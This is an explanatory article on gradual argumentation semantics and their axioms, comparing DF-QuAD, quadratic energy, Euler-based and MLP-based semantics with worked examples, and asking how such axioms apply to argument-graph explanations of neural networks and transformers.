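# Gradual argumentation axioms as requirements for explaining neural network decisions

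## What does it mean to explain a neural network as a set of arguments?

Gradual argumentation is a family of methods for computing a numerical strength for a claim from the reasons for and against it. It grew out of work in artificial intelligence on the logic of debate. Researchers have since used it to explain neural networks by treating a network's inputs or internal parts as arguments that attack or support its output. Its axioms are formal conditions on how strengths should behave. One requires, roughly, that making an attacker stronger never makes its target stronger. Whether such axioms can also serve as requirements for a good explanation of a network depends on what an "argument" corresponds to inside the network.

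### Attack, support and strength

*Evaluation of arguments in weighted bipolar graphs* (Amgoud and Ben-Naim, 2018) discusses an example about two restaurants, X and Y. Someone argues that Y serves good food because X does and both are Italian. One friend supports the argument by adding that the restaurants use the same products. Another attacks it by pointing out that they have different chefs. The original argument is a loose analogy, and it was weak before either friend commented.

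A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF) turns an exchange like this into a graph. *How Many Properties Do We Need for Gradual Argumentation?* (Baroni, Rago and Toni, 2018) defines a QBAF as a set of arguments, an attack relation, a support relation, and a function that gives every argument a base score, usually between 0 and 1. The base score is the argument's strength before its attackers and supporters are taken into account. A gradual semantics is a rule that computes a final strength for each argument from the whole graph. Usually the most important strength is that of the topic argument, which here is the argument that Y serves good food.

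Most gradual semantics compute an argument's strength in two steps, which *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (2026) describes. Aggregation combines the strengths of the attackers and supporters into one number, and influence uses that number to adjust the base score. Suppose the analogy has a base score of 0.4, the shared products 0.6 and the different chefs 0.8. Nothing attacks or supports the two friends' arguments, so their strengths equal their base scores. Aggregation by addition gives 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and the influence step then lowers the analogy's strength somewhat below 0.4, by an amount that depends on the semantics. The quadratic energy model, one common semantics, multiplies the base score by 1 − 0.2²/(1 + 0.2²), which gives about 0.38.

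The choice of formula can also determine whether an argument's strength changes at all, because attackers and supporters that balance under one aggregation function may not balance under another. *Aggregative Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Munro, Bloch and Lesot, 2026) gives the example of a topic argument with base score 0.5, attackers of strength 0.9 and 0.1, and supporters of strength 0.8 and 0.2. The strengths on each side add up to 1, so the quadratic energy model and the Euler-based semantics of Amgoud and Ben-Naim, which both use sums, leave the topic at 0.5. DF-QuAD instead subtracts each strength from 1 and multiplies the results on each side, which gives (1 − 0.9)(1 − 0.1) = 0.09 for the attackers and (1 − 0.8)(1 − 0.2) = 0.16 for the supporters. A smaller product means a stronger side, so the attackers win by 0.07 and the topic drops to 0.47.

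The field reached this form in stages. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) ignored the content of arguments and considered only which arguments attack which. Its verdicts were all or nothing. A set of arguments is admissible if no member attacks another and the set attacks everything that attacks a member. In 2001 Besnard and Hunter gave arguments numerical values instead. An unattacked argument gets 1, and any other gets 1 divided by one plus the sum of its attackers' values. If A attacks B and B attacks C, the values are 1, 0.5 and 0.67, so C recovers part of its strength because B is itself attacked. *Graduality in Argumentation* (Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex, 2011, first published in 2005) generalised this into two functions, one that combines the attackers and one that applies their joint effect. This is the split between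 aggregation and influence. *On the Acceptability of Arguments in Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex, 2005) treated support as a separate relation alongside attack. Base scores came from elsewhere, for example from users' votes in online debates. The QBAF combines attacks, supports, base scores and numerical strengths, and Dung's framework is the special case with no supports and every base score at its maximum.

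### A neuron as an argument

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function. A classic choice is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−z), which maps any total z to a number between 0 and 1. A multilayer perceptron is a network of such neurons in layers, each feeding the next.

Potyka (2020), in *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks*, observed that this is aggregation followed by influence. The weighted sum does the aggregating. The activation function, applied to the sum plus the bias, does the influencing. Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni (2023), in *SpArX*, use the same dictionary for a wider range of activation functions:

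| In the network | In the argument graph |
|---|---|
| Neuron | Argument |
| Positive weight | Support |
| Negative weight | Attack |
| Bias *b* | Base score, equal to the activation function applied to *b* |
| Activation (the neuron's output) | Strength |

An input to the network becomes an argument that nothing attacks or supports, with the input value as its base score.

A single neuron can represent the restaurant example. Its bias is −0.405, which the logistic function maps to a base score of 0.4. The shared products (0.6) have a weight of +1 and the different chefs (0.8) have a weight of −1. The weighted sum is −0.2, adding the bias gives −0.605, and the logistic function maps this to 0.35, which is both the neuron's activation and the argument's strength. In a network without loops, one forward pass computes every strength. Graphs with cycles are harder because repeated updating may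 never settle.

The translation differs from an ordinary debate in two ways. First, its edges carry weights, so one supporter can matter ten times as much as another of equal strength, which a plain QBAF does not allow. Second, the base score loses its usual meaning. Amgoud and Ben-Naim suggest that it may represent the certainty of an argument's premises or the trustworthiness of its source, but here it comes from a neuron's bias, which is set by training and not by anyone's judgment of credibility. Munro and colleagues list neuron biases as one of several interpretations of the base score, without endorsing any of them.

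For networks with logistic neurons, the correspondence is exact. This makes it formally attractive but, taken alone, nearly useless as an explanation, because a network with ten thousand neurons becomes a set of ten thousand arguments, most of them connected to hundreds of others. Potyka concedes that such networks "remain difficult to understand due to their size and density".

### Smaller models that stand in for the network

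Researchers usually explain a neural network with a surrogate, which is a simpler model. The best-known example is probably LIME, which takes one input, runs the network on many slight variations of it, and fits a simple model to the outputs. Ayoobi and colleagues instead build their surrogate from the network's own neurons. They group neurons in the same layer that give similar outputs across a dataset, replace each group with a single neuron, and interpret the smaller network as an argument graph.

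A surrogate can match its network in two ways that are easy to confuse. Prediction fidelity is how often, or how closely, its outputs agree with the network's, and structural faithfulness is how well its internal parts match the network's. Ayoobi and colleagues use squared differences to measure the shortfall in both. For prediction fidelity, they compare the two models' final outputs. For structural faithfulness, they compare each original neuron's activation with that of the merged neuron that replaced it, and sum over the layers.

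A surrogate can match a network's outputs perfectly without matching its structure. Suppose a network adds two positive inputs, *x* and *y*, with one hidden neuron carrying *x* and another carrying *y*. A surrogate whose first hidden argument carries *x* + *y*, and whose second is always zero, gives the right output every time, yet neither argument corresponds to a hidden neuron in the network. That surrogate is fine for someone who only wants to know what the network will predict, but it misleads a reader who takes the graph's middle layer as a description of the mechanism. Ayoobi and colleagues, for instance, show a graph for a network that predicts whether a person will reoffend within two years, in which one merged neuron attacks that prediction and two others support it. The graph must be structurally faithful to explain how the network reaches its output. Even a close match in activations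 is limited evidence of structural faithfulness, because it shows that two quantities move together on the data, but not whether they would respond alike if someone intervened on the network.

### The parts of a transformer

Large language models are transformers, networks with more varied parts than a multilayer perceptron. Rago's 2024 survey of argumentative explanations, *A Little of That Human Touch*, reports no known argumentative representation of a transformer.

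A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as a residual stream, which is the sum of the token's original representation and everything the layers have added so far. Because layers only add to the stream, a later layer can erase what an earlier one wrote only by adding its negative. The paper reports hints that some parts of the model do this.

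Two types of component write to the stream. An attention head, working at one position, assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, then adds a transformed, weighted mixture of their information to the stream at its own position. An MLP layer is a small multilayer perceptron that works on each position separately. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) explains that heads transfer information between token positions, while an MLP layer applies the same map at every position. Researchers also treat learned features as components. These are patterns in the activations that track some recognisable property of the text.

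Modern transformers normalise the stream, or rescale it, before a component reads it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the two common versions. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. In both, the divisor depends on the whole vector, so what one component writes changes how all the other components' contributions are scaled.

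After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the stream into one score for every token in the vocabulary. This score is the logit, and a further function, softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, Ferrando and colleagues can write a logit as a sum too:

logit = contributions of all attention heads + contributions of all MLP layers + contribution of the original token

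Each term is a component's direct contribution, which is the amount it adds to the logit through the residual stream, excluding its effects on later components. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents this calculation under its usual name, direct logit attribution. The sum is exact only if one holds the divisor of the final normalisation fixed at its value for the given input.

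This sum can be read as a debate in which positive contributions support an answer and negative ones attack it. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a model that places digits in a grid. One of its attention heads lowers a digit's logit throughout a column that already contains the digit and raises it when the digit is absent, so the head is an attacker on some inputs and a supporter on others. The table's rule for telling attacks from supports relies on the sign of a weight in a multilayer perceptron, which is the same for every input, so the rule does not carry over directly to a head like this one.

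The same paper checks its specialised heads by ablation, which means removing a component's output, or replacing it with a neutral value, and measuring what changes. Here the neutral value is the head's average output. If the logit of an excluded digit rises after the replacement, the head was lowering it. A head's measured effect under ablation can differ from its direct contribution, because ablation also changes the input to later components. Some of these may even compensate for the loss, which is called self-repair.

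### What an axiom could be about

Monotonicity requires that adding or strengthening an argument's attackers never raises its strength, and that adding or strengthening its supporters never lowers it. In the restaurant conversation, this is a rule for good debate. Someone who became more confident in the analogy because the chefs differ would be reasoning badly, or would have mistaken an objection for support. People defend or dispute the axiom in this sense by appealing to examples and intuitions about evidence, not to facts about neural networks.

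Monotonicity can also be a property of the formula inside an explanation. A proof can settle whether the quadratic energy model satisfies it before anyone has trained a network. Sometimes the designer builds the property in. Rago describes a procedure that treats some quantity in the model, such as an activation, as an argument's strength, and then uses an axiom to label connections. It labels a connection "attack" or "support" only if the connection behaves as the axiom says it should. The resulting graph respects the axiom by construction, so its doing so is little evidence that the labels describe the network's mechanism.

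Finally, monotonicity can be a claim about the network. Suppose a graph shows an attention head attacking the answer "Paris". On this reading, monotonicity implies that strengthening the head's output will not raise the logit for "Paris", which someone with access to the model can test. The prediction may fail even if the semantics satisfies monotonicity, because the semantics determines the strengths of arguments in the graph, not the model's logits.

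In Potyka's logistic networks, the argument graph and the neural network perform the same calculation, so a theorem about one is also a theorem about the other. That is not guaranteed for a surrogate with merged neurons or a graph drawn over a transformer. In those cases, the axioms are useful requirements only if the network could fail them and a test could detect the failure.

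## What do balance, monotonicity and directionality require?

An axiom for gradual argumentation is a condition that a semantics must meet on every graph, whatever its arguments are about. Quite different semantics can meet the same axioms, which is easiest to see by evaluating one small graph in several ways.

### One graph under four semantics

In this example, a topic argument has a base score β of 0.5, one supporter of strength 0.8 and one attacker of strength 0.4. *E* is the sum of the supporters' strengths minus the sum of the attackers' strengths, which is 0.4 here.

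- **DF-QuAD**, which Rago and colleagues introduced in 2016, subtracts each side's product, introduced earlier, from 1. For strengths s₁, s₂ and so on, this gives F = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…, and an empty side has F = 0. The topic moves towards 1 if the supporters have the larger F and towards 0 if the attackers do, and the gap between the two F values is the fraction of the distance it covers. Here the gap is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so the topic rises to 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.70.
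- **The quadratic energy model**, which Potyka published in 2018, moves the topic by the fraction E²/(1 + E²) of the same distance. That is 0.16/1.16, or about 14%, which gives 0.569.
- **The Euler-based semantics**, which Amgoud and Ben-Naim proposed in 2017, sets the strength to 1 − (1 − β²)/(1 + β·e^E), which gives 0.570.
- **The MLP-based semantics** is the logistic neuron with every weight set to +1 or −1. It applies the logistic function to ln(β/(1 − β)) + E, which gives 0.599.

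The table adds two variations on the graph, one with more supporters and one with the two strengths exchanged.

| Semantics | Supporter 0.8, attacker 0.4 | Three supporters of 0.8, attacker 0.4 | Supporter 0.4, attacker 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.700 | 0.796 | 0.300 |
| Euler-based | 0.570 | 0.840 | 0.438 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.569 | 0.900 | 0.431 |
| MLP-based | 0.599 | 0.881 | 0.401 |

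All four semantics raise the topic's strength in the first two cases and lower it in the third, but they agree on little else. DF-QuAD gives the highest value of the four with one supporter and the lowest with three, because *F* can never exceed 1 while *E* keeps growing. The axioms mostly fix the direction in which a strength moves, which is where the semantics agree, and leave open how far it moves.

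### Balance

The idea behind balance is that a topic's strength differs from its base score only when one side outweighs the other. Several conditions in the literature formalise this idea, and a semantics can meet one while failing another.

The weakest condition is about an argument on its own. Amgoud and Ben-Naim call it stability. With Att(a) and Sup(a) for the sets of attackers and supporters of *a*, and σ(a) for its strength, it reads:

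If Att(a) = Sup(a) = ∅, then σ(a) = β(a).

All four semantics leave a lone argument with base score 0.6 at 0.6. Besnard and Hunter's 2001 rule gives every unattacked argument the value 1, so it would violate stability here, although they designed it for frameworks without base scores.

Another condition is about evenly matched sides. Under the Franklin axiom, adding an attacker and a supporter of equal strength changes nothing:

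If β(a) = β(b), Att(a) = Att(b) ∪ {x}, Sup(a) = Sup(b) ∪ {y} and σ(x) = σ(y), then σ(a) = σ(b).

Suppose a topic with base score 0.2 has one supporter and one attacker, both of strength 0.6. The four semantics all return 0.2, but QuAD, the predecessor of DF-QuAD, returns 0.38, nearly double the base score. It averages one value computed from the attackers alone (0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08) and another from the supporters alone (1 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.68). In their 2018 version, Amgoud and Ben-Naim renamed this axiom strict Franklin and added a weaker one that lets an attacker outweigh a supporter of equal strength, but never the reverse.

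QuAD satisfies the version of balance that covers only a sole attacker or a sole supporter. *Context-aware feature attribution through argumentation* (Zhong and Negre, 2023) uses such a version, called weak balance, for a recommender system in which the features of an item, such as a film's actors, are arguments for or against recommending it. On a scale where 0 is neutral, weak balance requires a positive score when the only feature is a supporter and a negative score when it is an attacker. QuAD meets this requirement if the base score of 0.2 is treated as neutral, since 0.08 lies below it and 0.68 lies above it. Weak balance does not restrict the score when an attacker and a supporter are both present, which is where QuAD fails. A rule that always returned the base score would fail in the opposite way, because it would satisfy stability and Franklin but no attacker would ever lower a score.

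Amgoud and Ben-Naim extend the sole-attacker condition to larger groups with an axiom they call weakening. It requires σ(a) < β(a) when β(a) > 0 and every supporter of *a* can be paired with a different attacker at least as strong, provided that some attacker of non-zero strength is left over or some attacker is strictly stronger than its partner. Strengthening is the mirror image. A topic with base score 0.2, one supporter of 0.8 and attackers of 0.8 and 0.9 meets the condition for weakening. The quadratic energy model lowers its strength to 0.11, but QuAD raises it to 0.422. With a base score of 0.7, QuAD lowers it to 0.477, so whether QuAD raises or lowers the topic's strength depends on its base score.

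Pairing settles fewer cases than one might expect. If a supporter of 0.8 faces two attackers of 0.5, neither side can match the other argument for argument, so neither axiom applies. The semantics then differ even on whether the topic's strength rises or falls. Under the quadratic energy model, the attackers' total of 1.0 exceeds the supporter's 0.8, so a topic with base score 0.5 falls to 0.481. Under DF-QuAD, the attackers combine to F = 0.75, less than the supporter's 0.8, so the same topic rises to 0.525. Both results are consistent with every axiom in this section except one, which few semantics could satisfy.

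That exception comes from Baroni and colleagues, who fold the conditions above into a single principle:

- If the attackers and supporters are equally strong, σ(a) = β(a).
- If the attackers are stronger, σ(a) < β(a).
- If the supporters are stronger, σ(a) > β(a).

"Stronger" again means that a one-for-one pairing exists. Baroni and colleagues call a semantics strictly balanced if the converse also holds, so that a strength below the base score implies stronger attackers and a strength above it implies stronger supporters. If an argument has one supporter of strength 0.8 and two attackers of strength 0.5, neither side is stronger, so strict balance requires its strength to equal its base score. Both the quadratic energy model and DF-QuAD violate this. Baroni and colleagues prove strict balance only for formalisms that have attacks or supports but not both, where one side is empty and the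 two sides can always be compared.

Their principle has one setting for whether the inequalities are strict, non-strict, or strict except at the ends of the scale, and another for whether an argument of strength 0 counts. Amgoud and Ben-Naim make the second a separate axiom, neutrality, under which an attacker or supporter of strength 0 has no effect. The four semantics satisfy neutrality. One semantics that Baroni and colleagues analyse does not, because it divides the base score by 1 plus the number of attackers plus their average strength. A single attacker of strength 0 therefore cuts a base score of 0.6 to 0.3.

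### Monotonicity in number and in strength

Monotonicity compares two arguments, or one argument before and after a change. One form is about how many attackers and supporters there are. Amgoud and Ben-Naim call it monotony:

If β(a) = β(b), Att(a) ⊆ Att(b) and Sup(b) ⊆ Sup(a), then σ(a) ≥ σ(b).

The other form, reinforcement, concerns the strength of the attackers and supporters. Suppose *a* and *b* have the same base score and the same attackers and supporters, except that *a* has attacker *x* and supporter *x′* where *b* has attacker *y* and supporter *y′*. If σ(x) ≤ σ(y) and σ(x′) ≥ σ(y′), then σ(a) ≥ σ(b).

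Under the quadratic energy model, an attacker of strength 0.4 lowers a topic's strength from 0.5 to 0.431. Adding a second attacker of 0.4 lowers it to 0.305, which monotonicity allows. Doubling the first attacker's strength to 0.8 instead also gives 0.305, because the model depends only on the sum of the attackers' strengths. DF-QuAD also satisfies both axioms, but it gives 0.18 for two attackers of 0.4 and 0.10 for one of 0.8.

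A rule that averages attackers' strengths can satisfy one of the two conditions and violate the other. Let σ(a) = β(a) × (1 − the attackers' mean strength). Strengthening any attacker raises the mean and lowers σ(a), so reinforcement holds. But suppose β(a) is 0.5 and a has one attacker of strength 0.8, which makes σ(a) 0.1. Adding a second attacker of strength 0.2 lowers the mean to 0.5 and raises σ(a) to 0.25, so the extra attacker strengthens the argument it attacks.

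Amgoud and Ben-Naim prove that monotony follows from reinforcement together with neutrality, stability, directionality and independence (the condition that unconnected graphs do not affect each other), so the averaging rule must also break at least one of these axioms. Their proof idea is to add a new attacker in two steps. The attacker starts at strength 0, which by neutrality does not affect the target, and then rises to its actual strength, which by reinforcement cannot help the target. The averaging rule breaks neutrality, since adding an attacker of strength 0 lowers the mean.

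Both axioms have strict versions, which require the target's strength to change unless it is already 0 or 1. A rule that divides the base score by 1 plus the strength of the strongest attacker satisfies monotony but not strict monotony. For example, an attacker of strength 0.8 lowers a topic with a base score of 0.5 to 0.278, and adding a weaker attacker does not lower it further.

Baroni and colleagues again use one principle where others use several. If *b*'s base score is at least as high as *a*'s, its supporters are collectively at least as strong, and its attackers are collectively no stronger, then σ(b) ≥ σ(a). The principle therefore also requires that raising an argument's base score never lowers its strength, a condition that neither monotony nor reinforcement covers.

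Papers use "monotonicity", like "balance", for different conditions. *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (Rapberger, Russo and colleagues, 2025) separates conditions that compare an argument with its own base score from conditions that compare two arguments. Its "individual" monotonicity keeps an argument's strength at or below its base score when the attackers dominate the supporters, which other authors count as balance. Its "relative" monotonicity compares two arguments. Zhong and Negre's weak monotonicity is narrower. It covers only muting an argument, that is, setting its strength to 0. Muting an attacker must raise the target's strength, and muting a supporter must lower it. A rule can pass this test and still respond wrongly to smaller changes. Suppose an attacker of strength *s*, strictly between 0 and 1, multiplies the base score by 1 − s(1 − s). A topic with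 base score 0.5 then has strength 0.375 when s = 0.5 and 0.455 when s = 0.9. Muting the attacker raises the topic's strength to 0.5 in both cases, but the stronger attacker lowers it less than the weaker one does.

All these versions refer to the strengths of direct attackers and supporters, so they should not be extended to base scores elsewhere in the graph. Suppose *b* attacks both the topic and a third argument *c*, which also attacks the topic. The topic has base score 0.5 and *c* has 0.9. Under DF-QuAD, raising the base score of *b* from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the topic's strength from 0.086 to 0.138, although *b* attacks it. This violates no axiom, because strengthening *b* also weakens *c*, and the topic gains more from the weaker *c* than it loses to the stronger *b*. *Contestability in Edge-Weighted Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2026) restricts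 monotonicity for base scores to an attacker or supporter with exactly one path to the target, which excludes this case.

### Directionality

Directionality restricts which parts of a graph may matter to an argument:

If two graphs differ only in that one has an extra edge from *a* to *b*, and no path leads from *b* to *c*, then *c* has the same strength in both.

Directionality allows an argument's strength to depend only on what lies upstream of it, however remote. In a graph where *S* supports *T*, adding an attack from *T* on a third argument *X* must not change the strength of *S* or *T*. All four semantics satisfy directionality.

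Directionality is easy to break by accident. Suppose a designer wants to keep strengths in the quadratic energy model from changing too much in graphs with many edges, and divides each *E* by the largest number of edges entering any one argument. Let *S* have strength 0.8 and *T* base score 0.5, with *S* supporting *T* and *T* attacking *X*. The divisor is 1, and *T*'s strength is 0.695. If *S* also attacks *X*, then *X* has two incoming edges, the divisor becomes 2, and *T*'s strength drops to 0.569, even though no path leads from *X* to *T*. Amgoud and Ben-Naim object to a similar published semantics, whose values are guaranteed to converge only if a damping constant exceeds the number of edges entering any argument, because they want one rule for all graphs.

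Older, all-or-nothing semantics can also violate directionality. In Dung's stable semantics, a stable set contains no internal attacks and attacks every argument outside it. Two unconnected arguments, *A* and *B*, form a stable set together. If *A* attacks itself, no stable set exists, because any set with *A* has an internal attack and any set without *A* fails to attack it. *B* is then no longer in any stable set, even though the added attack has no path to *B*.

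Every semantics built from aggregation and influence satisfies directionality, because each update uses only an argument's own base score and the strengths of its direct attackers and supporters. Information therefore moves only in the direction of the arrows. Yin and colleagues and Rapberger and colleagues both prove this for all semantics of this form in their settings. DF-QuAD and the quadratic energy model both have this form, so directionality cannot help anyone choose between them. It excludes only rules that use information about the graph as a whole.

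### How many axioms are there?

Amgoud and Ben-Naim listed twelve axioms in 2017. The following year, Baroni and colleagues looked for fewer, broader principles. They collected 29 properties from earlier work, sorted them into 11 groups, and showed that suitable versions of balance and monotonicity imply all of the groups, but not the reverse. Sorting the properties also showed that many combinations of their settings gave sensible conditions that nobody had stated. *From fine-grained properties to broad principles for gradual argumentation* (Baroni, Rago and Toni, 2019) developed this analysis further.

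Directionality is not among the 29 properties, and it does not follow from balance and monotonicity, which compare arguments within a single graph. The rule with the graph-wide divisor satisfies both principles in every graph but violates directionality.

Other researchers added axioms, usually after finding a semantics that satisfied the existing ones but still behaved oddly. Potyka works with fourteen, the original twelve plus duality and open-mindedness. Duality requires attack and support to have mirror-image effects. For a topic with base score 0.5, swapping its attackers and supporters must turn a rise into an equal fall. The Euler-based semantics fails this requirement, as the first and last columns of the earlier table show, with a rise of 0.070 and a fall of 0.062. Open-mindedness requires that enough strong attackers can push any argument's strength arbitrarily close to 0, and enough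 strong supporters can push it arbitrarily close to 1. *Learning Gradual Argumentation Frameworks using Genetic Algorithms* (Spieler, Potyka and Staab, 2021) explains that monotonicity does not guarantee this. Under the Euler-based semantics, each new attacker lowers the topic's strength further, but the strength approaches β² instead of 0, so a topic that starts at 0.5 never falls below 0.25.

Amgoud and Ben-Naim's thirteenth principle, inertia, is unusual because it limits the size of a change. Adding one supporter may close at most half of an argument's remaining distance to 1. They wanted to prevent what they call a big jump. Under DF-QuAD, a supporter of 0.99 lifts an argument from 0.1 to 0.991, making a terrible argument stronger than its supporter. Their Euler-based formula gives 0.22, but it can still violate inertia when the base score is high. In 2018 they fixed this by replacing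 *e* with 2. The distance to 1 is then (1 − β²)/(1 + β·2^E), and one more supporter raises *E* by at most 1, which at most doubles the denominator and so at most halves the distance. The change also lowers the result in the four-semantics example from 0.570 to 0.548.

### Which semantics satisfy them?

Potyka compared the four semantics on his fourteen axioms. Two of them have not come up yet. Equivalence gives the same strength to arguments with the same base score and equally strong attackers and supporters. Resilience keeps an argument strictly between 0 and 1 if its base score lies there. In short form, with "except at 0 and 1" meaning that the axiom holds once one excludes base scores of exactly 0 and 1, his results are:

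| Axioms | DF-QuAD | Euler-based | Quadratic energy | MLP-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity (names do not matter), independence, directionality, equivalence, stability, neutrality, Franklin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strict monotony, strict reinforcement, weakening, strengthening, resilience | Except at 0 and 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Duality | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Open-mindedness | No | No | Yes | Except at 0 and 1 |

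The plain "yes" entries for weakening and strengthening under the Euler-based and MLP-based formulas need the same exception as in the DF-QuAD column. Both formulas leave a base score of 1 at 1 under any attack, and a base score of 0 at 0 under any support.

DF-QuAD violates strict monotony and weakening because the product in F saturates. Once an attacker has strength 1, one factor is 0, so the product is 0 and F stays at 1 however many attackers are added. If a supporter also has strength 1, the two F values cancel and the topic stays at its base score, even if it has many more attackers than supporters. DF-QuAD still satisfies non-strict monotony, because the topic's strength never moves in the wrong direction.

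Excluding base scores of 0 and 1 removes the exact tie in graphs without cycles, since no strength then reaches 1, but the practical problem remains. If a topic with base score 0.5 has one supporter and one attacker, each of strength 0.99, adding ten attackers of strength 0.9 lowers its DF-QuAD strength only from 0.5 to 0.495. That small change is enough to satisfy strict monotony. The product also explains why DF-QuAD fails open-mindedness. A single supporter of strength 0.8 keeps a topic with base score 0.5 at or above 0.4, no matter how many attackers are added.

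### Weighted edges and the double-ReLU semantics

Yin and colleagues study QBAFs with weighted edges, like those derived from neural networks, but with every weight between 0 and 1. They use the weights to let people contest a result. In their example, a recommender scores a film at about 0.83, a user thinks the score should be 0.3, and an algorithm looks for weights that produce the user's score.

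Weights need axioms of their own, and Yin and colleagues adapt four:

- **Edge-neutrality:** adding an edge of weight 0 changes nothing.
- **Edge-stability:** an argument whose incoming edges all have weight 0 keeps its base score.
- **Edge-directionality:** the weight of an edge into *b* does not affect an argument that *b* has no path to.
- **Edge-monotonicity:** a heavier attack never raises its target, and a heavier support never lowers it.

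If an attacker has strength 0.4 and the topic starts at 0.5, raising the attack's weight from 0.5 to 1 lowers the topic's strength from 0.481 to 0.431 under the quadratic energy model. All four semantics satisfy the four edge axioms, at least in graphs without cycles. But edge-monotonicity fails if raising one weight lowers another. Suppose the weights entering the topic are rescaled so that they always add up to 1, and its two attackers have strengths 0.8 and 0.2. When the strong attack has all the weight, the topic's strength is 0.305. Raising the weak attack's weight until the two weights are equal increases the topic's strength to 0.4.

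A different line of work changes the aggregation. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, start from cases where they find the existing semantics counterintuitive. In each, all base scores are 1:

- One attacker leaves the topic at 1 under the Euler-based and MLP-based semantics.
- The same attacker takes it to 0 under DF-QuAD. Adding another attacker and one supporter brings it back to 1.
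- Two attackers take it to 0.2 under the quadratic energy model. It stays at 0.2 after the addition of a thousand further attackers and a thousand supporters, although the two sides are then almost even.

They also present a more ordinary graph as evidence that the semantics can reach opposite conclusions. The topic starts with a score of 0.5 and has an attacker of 0.9 and supporters of 0.1 and 0.2. They report a final score of 0.62 under the MLP-based semantics and scores below 0.5 under the other three. The 0.62 is a mistake, because their own formula gives 0.35, and all four semantics lower the topic's score.

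Their remedy is to measure one side's lead relative to the amount of argument on both sides. They replace *E* with E × |E| / T, where T is either the total strength of all attackers and supporters or the larger of the two sides' sums. The double-ReLU semantics then rescales the base score to between −1 and 1, adds the new aggregate multiplied by an adjustable constant, clips the result to that range, and converts it back to the original scale. With T as the total and the constant at 1, this section's opening example scores 0.567. In the case with two surplus attackers, adding five attackers and five supporters brings the topic to 0.83, and adding more of both brings it closer to 1.

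Alfano and colleagues report that their semantics satisfies twelve axioms, including duality and open-mindedness. Their list omits Franklin and resilience, and the double-ReLU semantics violates both. Two attackers of strength 1 push a topic from 0.5 to 0, which resilience forbids. The conflict with Franklin is intended. The thousand additional attackers and thousand supporters form a thousand matched pairs, and Franklin requires that they make no difference. The quadratic energy model satisfies the axiom, so it stays at 0.2. Anyone who thinks a near-tie among two thousand arguments should pull the topic back towards its base score has to reject Franklin, and with it every semantics that depends only on the difference between the two sums.

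## Are these axioms good rules for weighing evidence?

We need a standard from outside the formalism, not another axiom, to decide whether a near-tie among two thousand arguments should pull a topic back towards its base score. Defenders of the axioms usually appeal to intuitions about debate and to what users need from a system. Probability theory is a stricter standard because it often gives a correct answer that a semantics can fail to produce.

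### The case for the axioms

Most defences of these axioms start from ordinary argument, where a good objection does not help the claim it targets. *Deep Argumentative Explanations* (Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2020) extracts argument graphs from neural networks and requires the arguments' strengths to satisfy properties of this kind, so that the graphs keep "natural features of human debates".

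The intuition is compelling in some settings. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) models citizens' opinions of possible peace agreements, each made up of clauses that a citizen does or does not endorse. Under monotonicity, an agreement with more endorsed clauses and fewer unendorsed ones is at least as acceptable to that citizen. The paper concludes that balance, monotonicity and duality are essential for this use, but it does not require strict monotonicity.

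Another defence is that the axioms make outcomes predictable. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* looks for changes to base scores that would put several topic arguments in a desired order. Monotonicity rules out some orders before the search begins, because if two topics have the same attackers and supporters and their own base scores are fixed, no change elsewhere in the graph can reverse their order. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) likewise presents computational argumentation as a framework for transparent and verifiable reasoning.

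Predictability also helps people contest a result. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) describes a web system in which language models generate arguments about a yes-or-no question and users can challenge mistakes in the reasoning. Users who add an objection need to know that it will not strengthen the claim they are objecting to. Under the averaging rule discussed earlier, a weak objection could strengthen it.

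These are real benefits, but an inaccurate rule can provide them too. A tally that adds a point for each supporter and subtracts one for each attacker is predictable and easy to contest. But it is badly wrong when nine of ten supporters repeat the same rumour. The appeal to intuition also has less support than its frequency suggests. In *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen looked for a defence of the principle that having fewer attackers is better, and found only references to experiments and the claim that the principle is "natural".

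### Adding up evidence

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Bayes's rule multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio. On a logarithmic scale, multiplication becomes addition:

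log-odds after the evidence = log-odds before + ln(LR₁) + ln(LR₂) + …

The sum is correct when the pieces of evidence are independent given the claim. This means that if someone already knew whether the claim was true, learning one piece would not help them predict the others.

Potyka's MLP-based semantics has the same form, because it adds the weighted strengths of attackers and supporters to the log-odds of the base score. One can therefore read the base score as a prior probability and each weight as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, where a strength of 1 means that the evidence is present. For example, if a claim has a prior of 0.5 and two reports support it, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, then each report adds ln 4, or 1.39, to the log-odds. The first report raises the probability to 0.80, and the second to 0.94.

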